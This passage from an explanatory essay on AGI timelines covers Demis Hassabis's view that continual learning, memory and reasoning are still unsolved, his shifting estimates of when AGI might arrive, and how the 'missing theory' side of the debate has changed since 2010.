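Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, also considers this problem unsolved. In an April 2026 interview, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he listed continual learning, memory and reasoning among the problems researchers still had to solve before AGI. The AAAI panel had named the first two a year earlier. Yet in October he said AGI could be only two to three years away, after saying five to ten years in December 2025.

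Hassabis's position is consistent because a missing idea may not take long to find, as McCarthy's reasoning about dates implied. It also shows how the dispute has changed since 2010, when the missing-theory side said the field had no idea how to build a general intelligence. That side's successors now mostly point to particular abilities that large neural networks lack, above all the ability to learn from a little experience and retain what they learn. Their opponents expect to add these abilities with more training, better data and perhaps one or two more techniques.
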